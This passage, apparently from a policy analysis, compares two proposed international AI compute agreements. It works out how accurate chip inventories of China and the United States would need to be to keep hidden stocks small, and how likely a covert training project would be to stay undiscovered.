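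Scher and colleagues' agreement needs a stricter inventory than Plan A because it would stop nearly everyone except a cheater from advancing. Suppose a country hid 100,000 H100s under each agreement. Under Plan A, with 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the hidden chips would be 0.05% of the total. Under Scher and colleagues' training limit of 10^24 FLOP, the country could use about 250 times the permitted computation in a month. The resulting model would be much stronger than models trained lawfully at that limit, at least until algorithms improved.

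The two groups also differ on how much preparation is possible. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years to build, and the supplement assumes that the United States does its part well. Scher and colleagues think their restrictions would be technically sufficient if states adopted them today, and worry that a long delay would let chip production spread. A 120-day deadline leaves little time to hide chips after signing, but also little time to settle discrepancies like South Africa's, which took years to resolve.

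### From a tolerable hidden stock to a required accuracy

Negotiators could decide how many hidden chips they are willing to risk, then divide that number by the country's total stock to get the required accuracy. The table applies this calculation to the estimates for the end of 2025 and to the scenario's total for 2029, assuming that China still has a tenth of the world's capacity and the United States 72 percent.

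| Tolerable hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | China, 2025 (1.8 million) | United States, 2025 (14.4 million) | China, 2029 (20 million) | United States, 2029 (144 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 83 percent | 10 percent | 7.5 percent | 1 percent |
| 100,000 | 5.6 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.06 percent | 0.007 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.0007 percent |

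If 100,000 hidden chips were acceptable, Greenblatt's figure of 5 percent error would have been just accurate enough for China at the end of 2025, but not for the United States. By 2029 the count of China would need to be about ten times more accurate to keep the risk the same. Better records could provide part of that improvement, since most of the chips would be new. But if an agency's error stayed at 5 percent, it could miss a million Chinese chips in 2029, compared with 90,000 in 2025.

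A less accurate count would be acceptable if cheating were likely to fail later. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought spies would be more than 70 percent likely to uncover a covert project, and that leaders who feared AI enough to sign such an agreement would not want to start one. Another replied that each country could still gain an advantage by cheating, so fear of AI would only make both sides set stricter limits and then break them. Neither offered evidence about how often governments discover secret computing projects.

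The chance of later discovery would help much more under Plan A than under a halt. If spies have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden project each year, a project that needs ten years has about an 11 percent chance of staying secret long enough, while one that needs a month has a 98 percent chance.
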